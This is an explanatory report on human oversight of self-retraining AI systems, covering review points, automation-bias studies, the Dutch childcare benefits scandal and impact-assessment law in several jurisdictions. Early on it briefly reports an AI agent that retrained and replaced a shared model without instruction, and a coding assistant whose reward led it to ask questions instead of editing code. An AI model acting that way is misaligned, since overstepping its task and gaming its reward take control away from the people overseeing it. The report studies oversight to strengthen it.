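An alarm or a log is useful only if someone has the power to act on it. In a retraining system, people can intervene at five points: when data enter the training set, when the objective or reward changes, when a new version is ready for release, when the system decides an individual case, and when the system may have to stop.

### What each oversight point requires

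| Oversight point | What the person must see | Time available | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting data to training | Where each batch came from, who or what supplied the labels, and which cases are missing | Until training starts | Exclude a batch or postpone training |
| Changing the objective or reward | The exact formula, what it leaves out, and examples of the behavior that scores highest | Days or weeks, because people choose when to make the change | Refuse the change, even if it would raise revenue |
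| Releasing a new version | Test results overall and by group, on labels that the system did not influence | Minutes to months, depending on the retraining cycle | Block the release |
| Reviewing an individual decision | The full case, the system's output and the main reasons for it | Often a few minutes | Change the decision without a penalty for disagreeing |
| Stopping or rolling back | Live alarms, complaints, and a fallback that works | Seconds to days, depending on the harm an error could do | Act first and report to management afterwards |

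A correction has a wider effect at some points in the retraining loop than at others. A loan officer who overturns a wrong refusal helps one applicant, while someone who removes a batch of bad labels helps everyone the next version would have misjudged. When Composer learned to ask questions instead of editing code, reviewing its answers one at a time would not have fixed the reward that caused this.

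Authority is easy to overlook. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite the doubts of some expert testers.

Permission to train a model should also be separate from permission to deploy it. The security company Irregular reports in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) that an AI agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced a shared model without being told to. An operator that lets an agent start training should therefore require someone else to approve the new model before it goes into use.

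### A yearly review and a release every five hours

A system that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor does, goes through about 1,750 versions a year. A yearly review examines one of them. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the next review comes six months later on average, after about 875 more versions.

Having a person approve every release isn't a good answer either. At an hour each, the approvals would add up to about one full-time job, spread over nights and weekends. If only one release in 200 is faulty, the approver may soon approve them out of habit. Most outcomes that could reveal a fault also arrive too late for a five-hour deadline.

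It makes more sense to match the review to how often each part of the system changes. People can examine the objective, the rules for admitting data and the release tests once a year, and whenever somebody wants to change them. Automatic tests, like those Cursor runs, can check each version and alert a person when a result crosses a limit.

One of those limits should apply to the total change since a person last approved a version. Suppose accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points with each release, too small a drop for the automatic tests to block. If the limit on the total is 2 points, the system would alert someone after 20 releases, or about four days. A bank that retrains monthly has 12 versions a year, so its staff can spend a day or more reviewing each one.

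### Do reviewers correct faulty outputs?

Many policies rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found little reason to think that people can do what the policies require. Reviewers rarely correct faulty outputs. Green also argues that having a human reviewer can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and let the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. He proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they justify its use, provide evidence that their form of oversight works, and let the public examine both.

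The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one applicant from each pair, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. One group decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that favored men and Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

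Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two points higher than the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion (reluctance to follow a system's advice) rather than automation bias (relying on it too much). Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI.

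The biased advice still changed the results. Participants who decided alone favored women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. Even weak influence can have this effect over many decisions. If advice raises the chance of choosing a man over an equally good woman from 50% to 55%, 10,000 such choices would select 5,500 men and 4,500 women.

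In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment was online and paid participants only about €4 to €6, so people with more time and responsibility might do better, or they might have more cases to get through. Green told the Financial Times that real overseers often work to a tight schedule (quoted by the Ford School, 2025).

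In a newer experiment at the University of Washington, people relied on AI much more heavily. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names or memberships signaled their race. The first round had no AI, and the others had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, which the researchers wrote to control the amount of bias. Participants favored the same group as a biased AI up to 90% of the time. The bias fell by 13% when they first took a test of unconscious associations.

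The difference between the two experiments may come from the task. Gaudeul and colleagues showed participants the AI's overall preferences and a grade for every characteristic, which made it easy to disagree with the AI. In the Washington experiment, participants had little basis for choosing between equally good candidates, so the AI's recommendation could decide their choice.

Review has also worked in practice. Green discusses staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help screen calls about possible child abuse. A software fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow these than correct ones. They had other information, such as what the caller had said, and this probably helped them notice when a score was wrong. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs has much less information for spotting errors.

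### How reviewers become part of the loop

In many systems, a reviewer's decision becomes the label for the next round of training. If the reviewer has seen the model's score, some of the model's errors can enter the training data as human labels.

Suppose a system flags 1,000 benefit applications, and 300 of them really contain a mistake. Reviewers find all 300. Without seeing the system's scores, they also wrongly reject 5% of the 700 correct applications, which is 35. If seeing high scores makes them more suspicious and they wrongly reject 15%, the number rises to 105. The records then list 405 applications as faulty, so the system appears to be right about 40.5% of its flags when the true figure is 30%. The next version then learns from the reviewers' mistakes.

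The strength of this effect can be written as a loop gain. Suppose a reviewer's estimate of risk is

label = w × model's score + (1 − w) × reviewer's own judgment.

If all training labels come from such reviews, the gain is w. With w = 0.9, 35% of an error in the score remains after ten cycles. The two hiring experiments suggest that w varies a lot between settings, so an operator needs to measure it.

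### Blind review of a sample

In blind review, people judge a case without seeing the model's output. If a fifth of the training cases get blind review, the gain in the last example falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and 4% of the error remains after ten cycles. This assumes that the blind cases resemble the rest and that training gives every label equal weight.

Blind review also measures how far seeing the score shifts reviewers' decisions towards it. The operator randomly hides the score for some flagged cases and compares the rejection rates. In the benefit example, the rates would be 33.5% without the score and 40.5% with it. The operator would need about 740 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

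Green cites evidence on having people judge a case before they see an algorithm's judgment, but trials that follow blind labels through several retraining cycles seem to be lacking. Blind labels are free of the model's influence but still contain the reviewers' own prejudices, such as the preference for Germans among participants who had no AI. Reviewers can also guess the score if they receive only suspicious cases, so the sample needs to include randomly chosen ones.

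Permanently hiding the score creates another problem, because the person making the final decision may need to know why the system flagged the case. A reviewer can instead record a judgment before seeing the score, then look at the score and its reasons and make a final decision. The system keeps both answers but trains only on the first.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's experience shows that hiding the score helps little if the rest of the process is unsound. The state pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and reclaims any excess later. Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud and had to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

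From April 2013 to November 2019, the authority used a self-learning "risk classification model" to decide which applications its staff would check. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) told parliament by letter that the model scored every new or changed application between 0 and 1 each month, before payments went out. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers, and the number sent depended on how many staff were available. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the number as 100 a month. Low-scoring applications passed automatically.

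Caseworkers did not know the score or the reason for selection. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. Amnesty International states that selection immediately suspended a family's benefits, but the ministry says existing recipients kept their old amount while a requested increase was on hold.

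The model first learned from applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. Later training also used cases the model had selected, along with some random ones. The labels were selective in the opposite direction from the bank's, because the tax authority learned mostly about applicants it considered risky. Staff could discover that a suspicion was false, but they would find mistakes in low-scoring applications only through the random cases.

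The childcare model gave applicants without Dutch citizenship a higher score. According to the ministry, this factor lost influence as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-citizens, and the authority removed it in October 2018. Review and retraining corrected the model, but this took more than five years, and non-citizens faced extra checks throughout.

Other patterns remained in 2019, when officials examined the 1,000 highest scores and found that single parents, city residents, non-citizens and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented. This was partly because poorer families receive larger benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias in the model.

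The caseworkers' labels were also flawed. If the authority lost a parent's documents, staff could wrongly reduce the benefit. Reviewed cases went back into training, so such a mistake could train the next version to treat a correct application as faulty, and hiding the score would not have prevented this.

### What the inquiries found

The regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the model's use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory because a less intrusive method was possible. It could not verify how the model had used citizenship before March 2016, because nobody had documented the earlier training. The tax authority had told the regulator in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, but its benefits director admitted in 2019 that the authority's statements had been wrong or incomplete.

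Amnesty International called the model's use racial profiling and recommended banning self-learning algorithms from public-sector decisions that affect people's rights. The ministry admitted that staff had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial results but had not thought enough about its purpose or its output as a whole. The authority stopped using the model in November 2019 mainly because it needed the caseworkers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints, rather than because of these faults. It shut the model down permanently in July 2020 over privacy law and adopted the impact assessment eight months later.

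The model was only part of the scandal. Parliament's first inquiry found that the finance ministry had run the benefits as a "mass process" and that judges had failed to protect citizens (DutchNews, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). A second inquiry concluded that bad choices in making and applying the law underlay much of the misery, and that the state had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters (Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024).

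| Came from the model | Came from policy and staff |
|---|---|
| Who got an extra check, and so whose payment was delayed | Reclaiming all of a family's benefits over a missing signature or a late payment |
| Higher scores for people without Dutch citizenship | Assuming intent or gross negligence when a supposed fraudster owed more than €3,000, which ruled out repayment in installments |
| New weights learned from earlier checks | Pressure to recover enough money to pay for the fraud checks |
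| No reasons for caseworkers to examine or pass on | Investigating all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after an alert about 120 to 150 people |

People are also responsible for what is in the left-hand column, because they chose the model's inputs, including citizenship. But the division helps show what a better model could have changed. Random checks under the same law would have spread the burden more evenly but still ruined families. The same model would have been much less destructive under a fairer law, though it would still have discriminated.

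A rough calculation also suggests that many families were accused without the model having selected their applications. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 7,900 over its lifetime, far fewer than the number of parents accused. The monthly number varied, so this is only an indication.

In 2021, the authority tried a different method on 500 applications for housing benefit. Caseworkers knew why they had received each case and told the applicant the reason. The new method did not learn its weights from past cases, and its developers decided not to reuse the old labels.

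### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in lending, hiring and public benefits. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organization that uses it. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

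As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

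When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work where applying it would be disproportionate.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. People have separate rights against fully automated decisions.

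Article 14 deals most directly with overseeing individual decisions and stopping the system. It does not itself require a person to approve new training data, a changed reward or each new version. An operator could therefore give reviewers a good interface and a stop button while the model they oversee changes every night. The duty to understand the system's limits would be hard to meet, because those limits might change overnight. Dutch caseworkers could not have interpreted their model's output because they never saw it.

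The Act also sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias and the uneven way the Act divides responsibility for it between providers and deployers. Much of the risk depends on conditions the deployer controls, such as workload and whether staff can disagree without repercussions. Awareness may not be enough. The professionals who used the generic AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew it could lead them to discriminate, but its advice still changed whom they chose.

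## Which laws require an impact assessment?

The Dutch tax authority adopted an impact assessment for its childcare benefits model only after shutting the model down. Several laws now require organizations to write an assessment before they use a system. The laws differ on who must write it and who can read it, and few require it to cover retraining.

### The GDPR and credit scores

Since May 2018, Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller, the organization that decides why and how the data are used, must carry out the assessment. One is always required when an organization systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and uses the results to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious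 effects. A bank that uses a credit model to approve loans meets this test.

The controller must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. If the risk would still be high, the controller must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts. Otherwise the organization can keep the assessment internal, and published examples are hard to find.

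The controller must review the assessment at least when the risk changes. Article 35 does not mention retraining, so the bank has to judge whether a retrained version changes the risk. Its own records may not help, because its decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

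In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided how this applies to SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to.

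The court did not define how strong the reliance must be. It would presumably be strong enough if w, the weight reviewers give to the score in the last section's formula, is close to one. The judgment matters for retraining because the company that updates a model is often not the one that refuses the loan.

### What counts as high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act attaches most of its duties to high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. One is to be a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, when the law already requires an outside body to check the product. The other is to have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas:

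- biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes.

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of the product route, and CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples of listed uses. A system in one of the eight areas can be exempt from the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

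These categories depend on a system's purpose, not on how strongly it affects its own training data. Credit and hiring models are on the list, and the Dutch childcare model probably would be too. Hospital risk scores are usually covered through the rules on medical devices. A news recommender or a coding assistant such as Composer is generally not covered, even if it retrains every five hours. Software that ranks city blocks for patrols, the type of system in which researchers have studied runaway feedback most closely, also seems not to be covered, because the entries on policing concern people rather than places.

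The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, and that the underlying obligations have not changed.

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems with a use listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
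| Systems built into regulated products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards on how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

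Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted to link the start date to the availability of the standards, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. The new regulation also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope and leaves AI requirements for machinery to separate rules.

A system type lawfully on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it can stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. ECNL, a civil-society group that opposed the delay, warns in *AI Omnibus* that companies are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market. For a system that retrains, the value of this exemption depends on whether a new version counts as a change of design, which the next section covers.

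### The fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, when they use AI for any purpose listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses CV-sorting software does not have to do this assessment. The duty starts on December 2, 2027, because it applies only to uses listed in Annex III.

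The deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how to complain. The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a form that the EU's AI Office is to supply. Public bodies must also register a summary in an EU database, although entries on policing and migration are not public.

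The deployer must update the assessment if it considers any of these points out of date. None of them directly concerns retraining. A benefits office's description of its staff, applicants and complaints procedure could stay accurate for years while the model changed every month. The deployer might not know about the changes, because it depends on the provider for information about the model's risks.

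The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A bank will therefore need both assessments, but it can build the AI Act assessment on the GDPR one.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's impact assessment requirement applies only to the federal government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The senior official in charge of the program must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into use, and must publish the results.

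The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version of the questionnaire, from May 2026. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the 41 safeguard questions are worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels of equal width, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

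The deduction for safeguards can lower a system's level. A system with 140 risk points is at 83%, which is Level IV. With 62 points for safeguards, its score falls to 119, or 70%, which is Level III. Under the directive's 2023 text, a Level IV system would need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, while a Level III system would need approval only from the head of the department. At both levels, a human has to make the final decision. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

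Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, covers a model for employment insurance claims. When new information arrives about an old claim, staff may have to recalculate the benefit, and about 300,000 such tasks build up each year. The department trained the model to predict whether the benefit would rise, fall or stay the same, so that it could close claims where it expected no change. The system scores 30 points, which puts it in Level I.

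| Questions | Points |
|---|---|
| Data, such as the use of personal information (4) and of several data sources (4) | 18 |
| Effects on people and the environment, how long they last, and the system's role in the decision | 9 |
| Consequences of not using the system | 2 |
| Type of decision (social assistance) | 1 |

In an earlier assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada gave a very similar model only 27 points but put it in Level II. The department had used an older version of the questionnaire, which probably had a lower maximum, so 27 points were a larger share of the total. Level II required an expert review and a public notice, neither of which Level I required.

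The form also omits the main statistical question, which is whether the model does better than chance. The department estimated that about 10% of claims would change and that its model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy, but the published answers don't make clear what the 90% measures. If 90% of the claims the model closes are truly unchanged, closing claims at random would do about as well. If the model instead finds 90% of the unchanged claims, it could be much better than chance.

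Wrongly closed claims also create selective labels, because nobody recalculates these claims unless the claimant asks. The department planned to have staff check a random sample of the closed claims. The project description includes this safeguard, but the form has no question about it.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) similarly criticized another Canadian assessment for asking yes-or-no questions with no room for explanation, and for giving no detail on the training or feedback that shaped the system's behavior. The current questionnaire does ask whether the algorithm will learn and evolve in use, a question that neither employment insurance assessment had to answer. But the nine questions in the algorithm section can together add at most 15 of the 169 points, so a system that retrains every night might get the same impact level as one that never changes.

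Departments must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that significant modifications call for a new assessment. Monthly retraining on the same kind of data changes neither function nor scope, so it may not trigger a review.

### California starts as Colorado stops

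California's privacy regulator adopted rules on risk assessments and automated decisions that took effect on January 1, 2026. They apply to businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 Californians. These businesses must assess the risk before using automated technology to make a significant decision about someone's finances, housing, education, job or health care. Much of a bank's customer data is exempt because a federal financial privacy law already covers it.

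A business that plans to use personal information to train a system for such decisions also needs an assessment, even if it has not used the system. This requirement comes closer to covering retraining than anything in the GDPR, although the rules do not require the business to state whether the training data came from the system's own earlier decisions.

The business must describe the purpose, the data, the benefits, the possible harms and the safeguards. For an automated system, it must also explain the logic, including assumptions and limitations, and how it will use the output. It must review the assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, which is one that creates or increases a harm or weakens a safeguard. A product that releases a new version every five hours would release 216 versions in those 45 days.

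Businesses that were already doing such processing have until the end of 2027 to complete their first assessments. From April 2028, they must send the regulator summary information, and the full assessment only on request. Separate duties on automated decisions start on January 1, 2027, and require a notice before use, an explanation on request and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out. These duties apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other information and has the authority to change the decision.

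Colorado has dropped a planned requirement for impact assessments. Its 2024 AI law, which never took effect, would have required them annually for high-risk systems, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It would also have required a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempted changes resulting from continued learning if the first assessment had anticipated them. Few laws have dealt with self-updating systems so directly.

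X.AI challenged Colorado's AI Act in court, and the state agreed to suspend enforcement while the case was pending. President Trump had also singled out the law in an executive order against state AI regulation, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Colorado's governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026.

Colorado's new law drops the impact assessment, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It gives consumers rights and requires transparency when automated tools materially influence important decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless X.AI's challenge delays it. The attorney general has until the same day to adopt rules on what companies must disclose, according to Greenberg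 Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

### US federal agencies and South Korea

The US government has no general impact assessment law for private companies, but it has rules for its own agencies. In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. National security systems are exempt.

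Before using such a system, an agency must assess the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. The agency must also set a schedule for reassessment. Someone who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official accepts the remaining risk in writing. The memorandum requires agencies to keep monitoring a system after launch, when it may change, but does not require them to assess feedback loops. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The agency does not have to publish the assessment.

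South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is less strict. A company that offers products or services with high-impact AI must "endeavor" to assess their effect on fundamental rights in advance. Companies have a commercial incentive to do so, since government bodies are supposed to give preference to products that have been assessed.

| Rule | Who assesses | When to update | Who sees the result | Retraining |
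|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Controllers whose data use is high-risk | When the risk changes | The data protection authority, if it asks or the risk stays high | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Public bodies, providers of public services, users of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance | When the deployer finds a point out of date | The market surveillance authority, and partly the public | Not mentioned |
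| Canada's directive | Federal departments | On a schedule, and when function or scope changes | The public | One question on learning in use |
| California's rules | Businesses above certain sizes | Every three years, and within 45 days of a material change | The regulator, on request | Training is a trigger |
| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Periodically | The agency | Only through monitoring |
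| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that offer high-impact AI, as a duty of effort | No date in the Act | No duty to publish | Not mentioned |

### Do organizations comply?

Canada has the longest public record. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, more than four years after the duty began, and nearly half concerned immigration. In the same year, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* compared 18 published assessments with a register of 303 uses of AI by government agencies in Canada. Many of those systems make no decisions about clients, so the comparison doesn't show that 94% broke the rules, but outsiders can't tell which systems should have had an assessment.

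The federal government published its own register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 entries and found that 86% described systems for internal use. Such systems can still harm the public. Staff use a triage tool like the employment insurance model, but claimants lose money when it is wrong. The paper also found that the entries contain little information about staff discretion, training or how the systems handle uncertainty. It warns of "visibility without contestability", in which people can see that a system exists but cannot challenge what it does.

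New York City's Local Law 144 has attracted more study, although it requires a bias audit rather than a full impact assessment. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using the tool after publishing that figure.

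For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's Local Law 144, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, and they criticized the law's vague definitions of a hiring tool and an independent auditor.

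Enforcement has been weak too. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city's own check had found one. Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

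These numbers measure paperwork. Evidence on whether assessments or audits make systems less harmful is much harder to find.

### Can an assessment lead to a refusal?

Even full compliance might not satisfy critics of risk regulation. Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that lawmakers in the US and Europe have chosen to treat the harms of AI as risks to manage. Risk regulation usually assumes that an organization will adopt the technology, so it tries to fix the system instead of asking whether anyone should use it. It works best for harms that are easy to count, can present a political choice as a technical one, and typically does not compensate the people who were hurt.

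In Canada's questionnaire, questions about data can add up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for all effects on people and the environment. The points assigned to each answer are judgments, such as 4 for using several data sources and 1 for a small effect on a person's rights, but the final score makes them look like measurements. No score requires a department to abandon the project. A very high score only leads to more safeguards and the need for approval from someone more senior.

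Kaminski also argues that this kind of regulation lacks the feedback of liability law, in which lawsuits by injured people change how companies behave. This weakness is serious for a system that retrains, because new harms can appear long after the assessment.

However, liability also has gaps. An applicant may never find out that an overly pessimistic credit model wrongly refused her. An assessment can examine that risk before the model refuses anyone. Some laws also require more than repairs. California states that the goal of its assessments is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, and US agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices. The legislature, rather than an assessor, chose the nine practices that the AI Act bans outright.

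Published assessments can also help people outside the organization. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses Canada's published assessments. San José, California, tested cameras and software that detected potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how researchers worked with the city's privacy office on a process that would let community groups respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Residents could use that process to object to detecting tents at all, a concern that error rates don't measure.

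## When does a retrained system need approval again?

Most of the laws in the last section require an assessment before a system goes into use but contain few rules for later versions. Product-safety law must be more specific, because a manufacturer has to show that a product meets the rules before selling it. A hiring system that retrains monthly would need twelve approvals a year if every retrained version counted as a new product, but if none did, the first approval would cover models that nobody had assessed.

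The EU and the US have chosen similar solutions. The manufacturer describes in advance what will change, how far it may change, and which tests each new version must pass. The assessor examines this plan together with the first version. Changes within the plan, called pre-determined changes, can then go ahead, but other significant changes require a new assessment.

### What the AI Act counts as a substantial modification

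Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. A "substantial modification" triggers a new one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for a Brussels think tank, explains the definition in Article 3(23). A change to a system already in use is substantial if

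- the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, and
- it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A change triggers a new assessment only if it is unplanned and affects compliance. A planned change therefore does not trigger one even if it affects compliance, although the system must still meet the requirements afterwards.

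The idea of a substantial change comes from the law on ordinary products. By CERRE's rule of thumb, based on the Commission's guide to that law, a change is substantial if it creates a danger, or a level of danger, that the first risk assessment did not cover and that requires extra safeguards. The new assessment does not have to repeat tests on anything the change does not affect.

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after launch, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the conformity assessment must have covered these changes, though recitals explain a law and are not strictly binding.

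A plan that specifies only monthly retraining is probably not enough, because the rule mentions performance and the plan doesn't state what results to expect. CERRE argues that changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. A more useful plan for a credit model might require staff to retrain it on the last three years of loans, keep its error rate below 8%, and keep error rates for different groups within 2 percentage points of each other.

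Who checks the plan also matters. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*, providers of hiring, credit-scoring and public-benefits systems carry out the assessment themselves, with no outside body involved. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A company that sells hiring software could write a plan that permits many changes, approve it, and rarely face another assessment. National authorities can still object, but only after the system is in use.

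The same test affects older systems, which are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Recital 177 of the Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older system never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so no earlier plan could have covered its retraining. It is therefore unclear whether routine retraining would end the exemption.

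### The duty to deal with feedback loops

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, contains the Act's most direct rule on feedback loops. If a high-risk system continues to learn, its provider must design it to remove, or at least minimize, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect its later inputs. The provider must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

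Read literally, the rule on "possibly biased" outputs covers only some of the feedback loops in earlier sections. A hospital model's correct warning can lead to treatment that changes the patient's recorded outcome, and retraining on that record can make the next version worse. It is not obvious that a correct warning counts as a "possibly biased" output.

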